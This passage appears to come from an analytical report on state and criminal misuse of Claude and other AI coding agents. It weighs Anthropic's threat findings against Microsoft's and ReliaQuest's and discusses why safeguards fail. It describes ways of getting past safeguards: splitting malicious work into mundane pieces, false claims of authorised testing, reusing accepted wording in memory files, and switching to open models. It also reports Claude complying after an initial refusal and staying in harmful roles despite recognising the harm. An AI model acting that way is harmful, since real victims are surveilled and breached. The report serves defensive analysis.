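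Microsoft's list of indicators includes all four domains and all three network addresses on ReliaQuest's list, so the two companies were evidently looking at the same campaign. Microsoft cites ReliaQuest's work, so its list isn't fully independent. But Microsoft says it first saw six of the seven shared indicators before ReliaQuest published.

Their findings support some parts of Anthropic's case much better than others:

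| Anthropic's claim about GTG-20006 | What the other companies found |
|---|---|
| It redirected hotel guests' traffic | Microsoft and ReliaQuest both observed this |
| It got in with stolen administrator credentials from at least three hotel Wi-Fi vendors | Neither confirmed the method |
| It abused genuine sign-in pages and registered its own devices with victims' organisations | Microsoft observed both |
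| Its Windows malware stopped security updates | Microsoft analysed a program that does this |
| It had malware for Android phones and iPhones | Microsoft found signs of Android targeting but reported none for iPhones |
| It is linked to Midnight Blizzard | Microsoft agrees; ReliaQuest noted a likeness to a different Russian group |
| AI helped at every stage | Microsoft says AI supported "a significant portion" of the operations, but doesn't name a model |
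| Agents rebuilt the malware until nothing detected it | Microsoft saw rapid changes to the malware but didn't report that agents made them |
| It stole drone software and North African identity records, and watched private cameras | Neither covers these |

Microsoft and Anthropic use different names for the malware, but at least one program seems to be the same. Anthropic lists "CloudSyncSvc", and Microsoft describes CornFlake, which is disguised as a "Cloud Sync Service" and is controlled from a panel labelled "CloudSync Console".

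The companies also describe the targets differently. ReliaQuest saw traffic from financial, legal, healthcare, energy and retail organisations, and concluded that the attackers were targeting travelling employees in general. Anthropic reports a particular interest in people connected with Ukraine. Both can be right, because a hijacked hotel network exposes every guest who connects. According to Anthropic, the group then combined hotel records with data from guests' devices to decide whom to pursue.

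ReliaQuest compared the attackers with APT28, a group that belongs to Russian military intelligence, whereas Western governments attribute Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service. But Capraro and colleagues did not attribute the attacks to APT28 or any other group, and they listed several differences from APT28's earlier work. For example, these attackers redirected every DNS request instead of selected ones, which may be a sign of a less careful group. Microsoft also noticed the similarities to APT28, but found closer technical links to a known Midnight Blizzard phishing team. Microsoft's attribution is more convincing because it rests on more evidence, including the choice of victims and how the attackers extracted email.

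Microsoft's evidence of AI use is thinner. Its main published clue is a password-stealing script with full comments, which mention specific Microsoft detections and explain how the code avoids them. Microsoft concludes from the comments and the consistent coding style that the author might have used AI. The comments fit Anthropic's description of agents rewriting malware after a detection, but a tidy human programmer could also have written them.

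Capraro and colleagues studied the same campaign and didn't report that the attackers used AI. A hijacked gateway behaves the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the attackers' software, so this isn't evidence against Anthropic's account. It does suggest that many attacks carried out with AI will look ordinary to people investigating from the victim's side.

Microsoft's support for the AI claim may not be independent either. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for help with the investigation but did not specify what they contributed. If it learned about the group's use of AI from Anthropic, the two reports amount to one source on that point. Microsoft's analysis of the malware and the hijacked networks does not have this problem, because it could examine those directly.

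Microsoft was still investigating how the attackers had reached the gateways, but noticed that many affected networks used similar equipment and management systems. ReliaQuest suspected, with only low to medium confidence, that the attackers got in through exposed control pages with weak or reused passwords. Anthropic attributed the access to administrator credentials stolen from the vendors that run the Wi-Fi, which would account for the pattern Microsoft saw. The vendors could confirm Anthropic's explanation from their own records.

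### Figures that only Anthropic has

Outsiders can't calculate how long Anthropic took to ban any of the six actors. For the Russian group, public dates give only a wide range. Microsoft traces the group's AI-supported phishing to February 2026. By 31 July, Anthropic had helped investigate attacks that Microsoft still described as ongoing. Anthropic's reporting period ended in August. If the group started using Claude in February, the first ban could have come anywhere from a few days to almost seven months later.

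The report gives durations for the other cases, but these don't show how quickly Anthropic noticed the activity, which would matter a great deal to victims. ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks, and the hacktivist's campaign ran for a month. Anthropic may have needed all of that time to notice, or it may have noticed early and spent some of it tracing related accounts.

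Outsiders also don't know what started each investigation. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four sources of leads (detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources) but doesn't give the share that comes from each.

After the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic wrote that it was prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early. Several later operations ran autonomously for hours or days and would have been a good test of those prototypes, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the prototypes caught any of them. It also says it updated its classifiers and expanded its probes after studying the 832 banned accounts. Outsiders can't judge how much either change helped without results from before and after.

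To count false alarms, an outsider would need to know how many accounts investigators suspected of hacking and then cleared. The study of 832 accounts doesn't give this number because it includes only banned accounts. Anthropic's public count of overturned bans doesn't help much, since it covers every kind of violation and leaves out accounts that investigators cleared without a ban.

Anthropic has less reason to keep figures such as the median time to ban or the number of cleared accounts secret than it has to conceal its detection signals, because those figures would do little to help attackers avoid detection.

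### Operations that other people find

The number of missed operations is the hardest figure to get, because even Anthropic can't count operations it hasn't found. But it could estimate the number the way biologists estimate fish populations. They mark and release some fish, then later check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose Anthropic has found 40 hacking operations that used Claude, and outside companies have separately found 10, four of which are also on Anthropic's list (all invented figures). Anthropic caught four of the outsiders' 10, or 40%. If it caught the same share of all operations, the total would be:

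40 / 0.4 = 100

Anthropic would have missed 60 operations. Outsiders would have found six of those, leaving 54 that nobody had found.

The method works only if the two lists are independent, and in practice they aren't. Companies exchange tips, and noisy operations are easier for everyone to find. Both increase the overlap between the lists, which makes Anthropic's coverage look better than it is. The estimate of missed operations would therefore probably be too low.

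An outside company would also have to know that an attacker used Claude, and the hotel campaign shows how difficult that is. ReliaQuest was the first of the three companies to publish, but it hadn't reported any use of AI by the attackers, so it couldn't have put the campaign on a list of Claude cases. The order of publication also doesn't show who discovered the campaign first, since Anthropic may have known about it for months before July.

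The outside tips about the Russian radio propaganda and the Kenyan political posts are some direct evidence of what a provider's own detectors miss. In both cases, someone without access to Claude's logs noticed something that Anthropic apparently hadn't. Neither case involved hacking, so they can't show how often detectors miss intrusions.

Other AI companies publish similar reports. Google described an increase in attempts to copy its models by collecting their answers, and said it had detected, disrupted and mitigated this activity. It also uses what it learns to strengthen its classifiers and its model. These reports are useful for comparing attackers' methods across products, but much less useful for comparing the companies' detectors, because a company that reports more cases may have better detection, more attackers or a greater willingness to publish.

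David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works on adversarial security at Google, warned that press coverage could discourage companies from publishing such reports. Headlines tend to blame the AI company for the misuse, although the public often learns about it only because the company investigated. "If we don't incentivize (or require) companies to share this stuff, they'll stop," Agranovich wrote in a post that Martin quotes. That risk is real as long as disclosure is voluntary. But criticism can also improve what companies disclose. The researchers who criticized the 2025 report asked for indicators, and the next report included them.

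## What the cases imply about safeguards on coding agents

Anthropic doesn't publish how often its safeguards miss an attack, but it describes some failures. The most informative are in the surveillance, weapons and biology chapters, where people faced the same kinds of refusals, classifiers and bans as the hackers.

### Harmful work in harmless pieces

GTG-30006, the Iranian spyware developer, targeted people inside Iran. The developer disguised the pages that delivered the malware as tools for getting around censorship or as a Farsi news brand, and designed them to attack only visitors with Iranian IP addresses. The main program recorded what victims typed into Telegram, took screenshots and extracted passwords from Chrome. The developer also used Claude to design tools for copying whole Microsoft 365 mailboxes.

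Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the developer divided the work into ordinary-looking web-development jobs and spread them over later, smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the divided work, so the size of the drop in refusals is unknown.

Even refusing nine in ten requests protects less than it seems to, because a user who keeps trying can sometimes get past a refusal. In another surveillance case, a user linked to a Chinese municipal security body asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive summonses and close monitoring. In a related case, Claude complied across many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

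Anthropic admits that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in these cases. Disguised requests can't explain every failure, because the request for the report was clear enough for Claude to refuse it once. Similarly, in a few exchanges on the fake dating apps, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character, including when users disclosed serious illness. More context won't fix this kind of failure, in which the model doesn't act on information it already has.

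More context should help when a project is divided into pieces, though. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to a spyware developer, and such a developer is twice as likely as an ordinary programmer to request each piece (both figures are invented). One piece raises the odds to only 2 in 100,000. If the pieces are independent evidence, ten of them multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, which raises the probability to about 1%. Twenty multiply the odds by about a million, making the account roughly ten times as likely to belong to a spyware developer as not.

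A provider therefore has good reason to judge whole sessions and accounts. But GTG-30006 used free accounts in 16 organisations, each with a single operator. Twenty pieces spread evenly over 16 accounts would leave only one or two in each, and that evidence would be nearly useless until investigators linked the accounts.

Requests seen together can reveal a lot about a project's purpose. The weapons group in Yemen hid what its software was for and split the work across sessions, and the safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. A drone hobbyist might ask for help with an autopilot or a flight simulation. But the group also worked on a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km and returned within hours of a failed rocket test to find out what went wrong, which few hobbyists would do.

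The purpose may also appear openly elsewhere in the account. A Russian buyer of goods with both civilian and military uses sent Claude requests that Anthropic calls "individually mundane", such as price enquiries and tender documents. The buyer also had Claude write briefings to a director that explicitly described how to get around European trade controls.

Dividing the work is thus a serious problem for a safeguard that scores one request at a time, but less of a problem for a reviewer who can see the whole account. Reviewing whole accounts requires the provider to keep and examine more of every customer's work, including the work of customers who have done nothing wrong.

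### Skills that attackers and defenders share

Reviewing all of an account's activity may still not reveal whether its owner is a criminal or a penetration tester. The security company CrowdStrike found four hacking groups that used Claude and DeepSeek models between May and August 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), a summary of a WIRED article. The groups often got past the safeguards by presenting their attacks as authorised security testing, as the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign had done.

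The tools are as ambiguous as the requests. ARTEX, a free framework released in July 2026, uses several AI agents to run a penetration test from the first scan to the removal of data. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says that its developer meant it for authorised tests within an agreed scope. Since at least August, criminals and other attackers have used it against banks, governments, hospitals and many other organisations.

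Anthropic has thought about this problem most explicitly in biology. One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of toxins from venomous animals and a program that optimised them. The stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the atlas also contained starting points for molecules that paralyse. Another researcher redesigned toxins and asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports for a national programme. Anthropic's classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to keep known weapons from novices.

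Anthropic concludes that when nobody can reliably identify a user's intent, "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". It now considers trusted-user programs the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. It also notes that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, so a filter that looks for stated intent will mostly catch careless people.

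The user may not know the intent either. Most of the thousands of scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive research. A programmer hired to write one component of a hacking tool could be similarly unaware of its purpose.

The comparison with hacking is good but not exact. An intrusion's legitimacy depends largely on whether the system's owner agreed to it, which is a fact outside the conversation. A provider can sometimes check this, for example by asking a tester to place a code on the target's website to show that the owner is cooperating. This would stop some impostors, though an intruder who already controlled the website could place the code too.

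Once an attack is under way, the content of requests can also distinguish an attacker from an honest tester, who has no reason to write an extortion demand or sort a foreign prosecutor's mail. This is harder when the work happens in a lab or before there is a victim, as with GTG-10007's research on security appliances. In these cases, verified access works better than a more accurate classifier because the text doesn't contain the evidence a classifier would need. However, an approved tester can still attack someone without permission.

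### Agents that keep working unattended

An agent can move on to the next task after a refusal, while a person who has to type every request may give up after a few. According to Bot Mutiny, all four groups that CrowdStrike studied had found ways to run their campaigns autonomously for relatively long periods. GTG-50020, the criminal who attacked AI companies, had agents that tested web applications without supervision. They were set up to exploit any flaws they found on live systems without a person's approval.

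Some protections built into coding agents don't help when the user is the attacker. For example, Claude Code can ask the user's permission before it acts, which protects the user from the agent's mistakes but doesn't protect anyone else from the user. An attacker who finds wording that Claude accepts can also save it in a skill or memory file and reuse it in every session.

An agent needs instructions to work alone for hours, and those instructions are evidence. In an influence operation that Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a master file described the mission as dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. The file was part of hundreds of sessions and named the senior officials who were to receive the work. A Chinese state security bureau wrote up its surveillance workflow as a manual for colleagues, including the prompt to use.

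Attackers can hide the purpose of an operation from the agent, but then they have to hand out the work in small pieces and put the results together themselves. To have the agent plan and carry out the whole operation, they have to give it enough context to do so. They can claim a false purpose, such as an authorised test, but they still have to give the agent the real targets and stolen passwords.

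Other people may also find the record. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes prompt logs that Cisco Talos, a security research group, collected from attackers' own machines. The logs came from Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Google's Gemini, so the problem isn't confined to Anthropic. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike recovered ARTEX configuration files and session histories from attackers' servers. Such traces can survive even when the attacker uses a model that no provider controls.

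A good record helps investigators more than victims. The Emirati file had already been used in hundreds of sessions when Anthropic removed the account. To stop unattended work earlier, a provider would have to examine these files automatically when an agent loads them. That seems worth doing, because one file can govern thousands of later commands, and reading it once takes much less work than judging each command separately. An attacker could respond by keeping the files vague, but that would probably also make the agent less useful.

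### Hours to breach, days to ban

The reported breach times imply that a ban will often come too late for the first victim. How much it protects later victims depends on how long the campaign lasts. The table applies three possible response times to four of the cyber operations, assuming that each went at a steady pace and that the response would have cut off all of the attacker's access to Claude. The ten-day response time is how long Anthropic spent mapping the 2025 espionage campaign, though it banned accounts during that period.

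| Operation | Done after 1 hour | Done after 1 day | Done after 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of one company's cloud systems, about 3 hours | About a third | All | All |
| Theft of 2,100 sets of login tokens, about 34 hours | About 60 sets | About 1,500 sets | All |
| Attacks on about 30 AI companies, about 4 days | The first company | 7 or 8 companies | All |
| Hacktivist's 14 break-ins, about a month | None | None or one | 4 or 5 break-ins |

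A response after one day would not prevent the cloud takeover, but it would spare about 22 of the 30 AI companies and nearly all of the hacktivist's victims. A response after ten days would still prevent about two-thirds of the hacktivist's break-ins. A provider that can't react within an hour can therefore still prevent a lot of harm, and it would prevent much more by responding in one day instead of ten.

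These are best cases, because cutting off all access is harder than banning an account. GTG-50020 switched automatically to stolen keys, and the hacktivist used only stolen keys. Attackers also don't work at a steady pace, so one who has prepared a list of targets and a working method could attack all thirty companies on the first day.

A late ban can still help the first victim. If Claude was searching the company's data stores after the cloud takeover, a ban would have slowed the theft. A warning from the provider would also let the company change its passwords before the thieves used or sold them.

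Some attackers give the provider much more time to intervene because they build their tools before they attack anyone. GTG-30006 used Claude to develop and test malware, not to run live operations. A ban during that work could protect the first victim as well as later ones. The ShinyHunters affiliates left less time to intervene, since an attacker who already has a working password needs little preparation.

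Victims' own defenders also have little time to coordinate a response, according to the FBI. It says some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, though the framework produces a lot of suspicious traffic that may set off alerts. Martin reports that the UK's NCSC is more optimistic. It considers these frameworks easy to detect, at least until their makers put more effort into stealth, and believes good basic security would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

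Both agencies may be right, because even a fast attack that depends on a forgotten password fails if the password no longer works. Automatic blocking and ordinary security therefore matter more to the first victim than bans do.

The number of campaigns may also grow faster than the number of investigators. Geller (2026) reports in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* that CrowdStrike warned low-skilled hackers are likely to become far more dangerous over the next 12 months. If that happens, a provider would have to end many short campaigns by people it has never encountered, and what it learns from banning one of them may not help much with the rest.

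### Attackers who move to other models

Vehent, a security engineer, argues that bans are "a control that only exists while the attacker chooses to be a customer". Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where there is no account to ban and no company can watch their requests.

The main evidence is a series of attacks on South Korean financial institutions, seven of which disclosed breaches in late September and early October. The attackers used ARTEX mainly with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in supporting roles. According to the FBI, they took the personal information of about 67,000 people. Zhipu had tried to use answers from American models to make GLM-5.3 better at hacking, but nothing published shows that those answers made a difference in the Korean attacks.

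The attacks didn't require an exceptionally capable model. Some of the Korean services returned a customer's data to anyone who supplied the right identifier, without checking whether that person was allowed to see it. Vehent writes that security engineers have been reporting this kind of flaw for twenty years. The agents found the flaws and repeated the queries in bulk.

These attackers may have had reasons besides blocks on Claude for choosing other models. The FBI found that most of the attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX it analysed used Chinese models, especially the DeepSeek Flash family. It attributes this to the models' capabilities, their fairly low cost, and their lack of noticeable safeguards when the user describes the work as penetration testing. Only the last reason concerns safeguards, so an attacker who picked DeepSeek because it was cheap might have picked it even if Claude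 had answered every request.

Some attackers who use open models could still be cut off from the model. Companies rent out access to open models, and they could close an attacker's account. ARTEX can also connect to outside providers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Vehent's argument applies fully only to attackers who run the model themselves.

The four groups that CrowdStrike studied largely used versions of Claude, though they could have relied entirely on DeepSeek's free models. Claude may have been so much better that getting past its safeguards was worth the effort, in which case denying it to attackers has real value. Another possibility is that the safeguards were so easy to get past that the groups had no reason to switch. Their success with stories about authorised testing gives this second explanation some support.

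A provider can act when users switch between its own models. A researcher in one of the biological cases spent several weeks and thousands of messages on work with bird flu, including plans to introduce mutations linked to spread among mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on the stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that these models mainly gave clerical help with data analysis and study design.

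That is the best evidence that pushing someone towards a weaker model can reduce the harm, although it rests on Anthropic's own estimate. It also shows a gap, which Anthropic could close by extending the stronger safeguards to its older and smaller models. Doing so would inconvenience more users who mean no harm, and the weakest models may not be dangerous enough to justify that.

The benefit of blocking depends on how many people move and how good their alternative is. Let d be the share of blocked attackers who switch to another model, and r the harm they can do with it, as a fraction of what they could have done with Claude. If those who don't switch give up, the share of the harm that blocking prevents is:

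1 − d × r

Suppose 80% of blocked attackers switch to an open model (all figures here are invented). If that model is 90% as useful for routine break-ins through old flaws, blocking prevents 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28% of the harm. If it is only 30% as useful for research on unknown flaws in security products, blocking prevents 76%. So strict blocks are easiest to justify for the most demanding work. For routine attacks, they prevent a smaller share of the harm and still get in the way of honest testers.

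This benefit will shrink if open models improve faster than Claude. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, could speed up their improvement. Anthropic reports from its own research that distilling a leading model can give another model dangerous cyber or biological abilities, even when few of the answers concern those subjects. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a model trained on its answers.

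Withdrawing the attack tools has had a limited effect too. The developer of ARTEX took down its public code on 8 October, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remained available. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, though some may belong to honest testers. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a company discontinued an AI testing tool after attackers abused it, but independent copies stayed available.

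Once attackers are driven away from Claude, Anthropic can no longer learn their methods or warn their victims, a drawback the formula leaves out. This is a reason to investigate an account before the attacker moves on and to share the findings with companies that may host the attacker next, though it isn't a good argument for helping attackers.

### What is particular to coding agents

Most of these problems would exist without coding agents. GTG-30006 divided its work on free accounts for the ordinary chat assistant. The biology researchers' requests would have been ambiguous in any product because of their subject. People can also leave any AI service for a rival. Guru and colleagues found that the choice of interface didn't predict risk, which is weak evidence for the same conclusion.

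Unattended work isn't unique to coding agents either. The propagandist in Bangladesh relied on ordinary scripts, one of which queued videos up to a month ahead. A group in China used Claude's code execution environment to turn 15 to 30 or more news articles a day into government briefings with little human help. Neither operation needed an agent that could break into a network, and a provider that monitored only Claude Code could have missed both.

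Coding agents make the biggest difference when Claude can act on somebody else's systems and choose its next step based on the result. An agent can read an error, try another password and continue within seconds, whereas a fixed program stops when it meets something its author didn't expect, and a chatbot's user has to copy each answer to the victim's network by hand. The agent's ability to adapt this quickly makes three-hour breaches easier and leaves a reviewer little time to intervene.

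Claude has to produce each command before a coding agent can run it, which also gives the provider something to check that a chat often lacks. A safeguard at that point can weigh what the agent has just done and is about to do, as well as what the user claims to be doing. It could have stopped a ShinyHunters affiliate partway through a company's cloud systems, but it would not have stopped the Iranian developer, who ran the finished malware without Claude.
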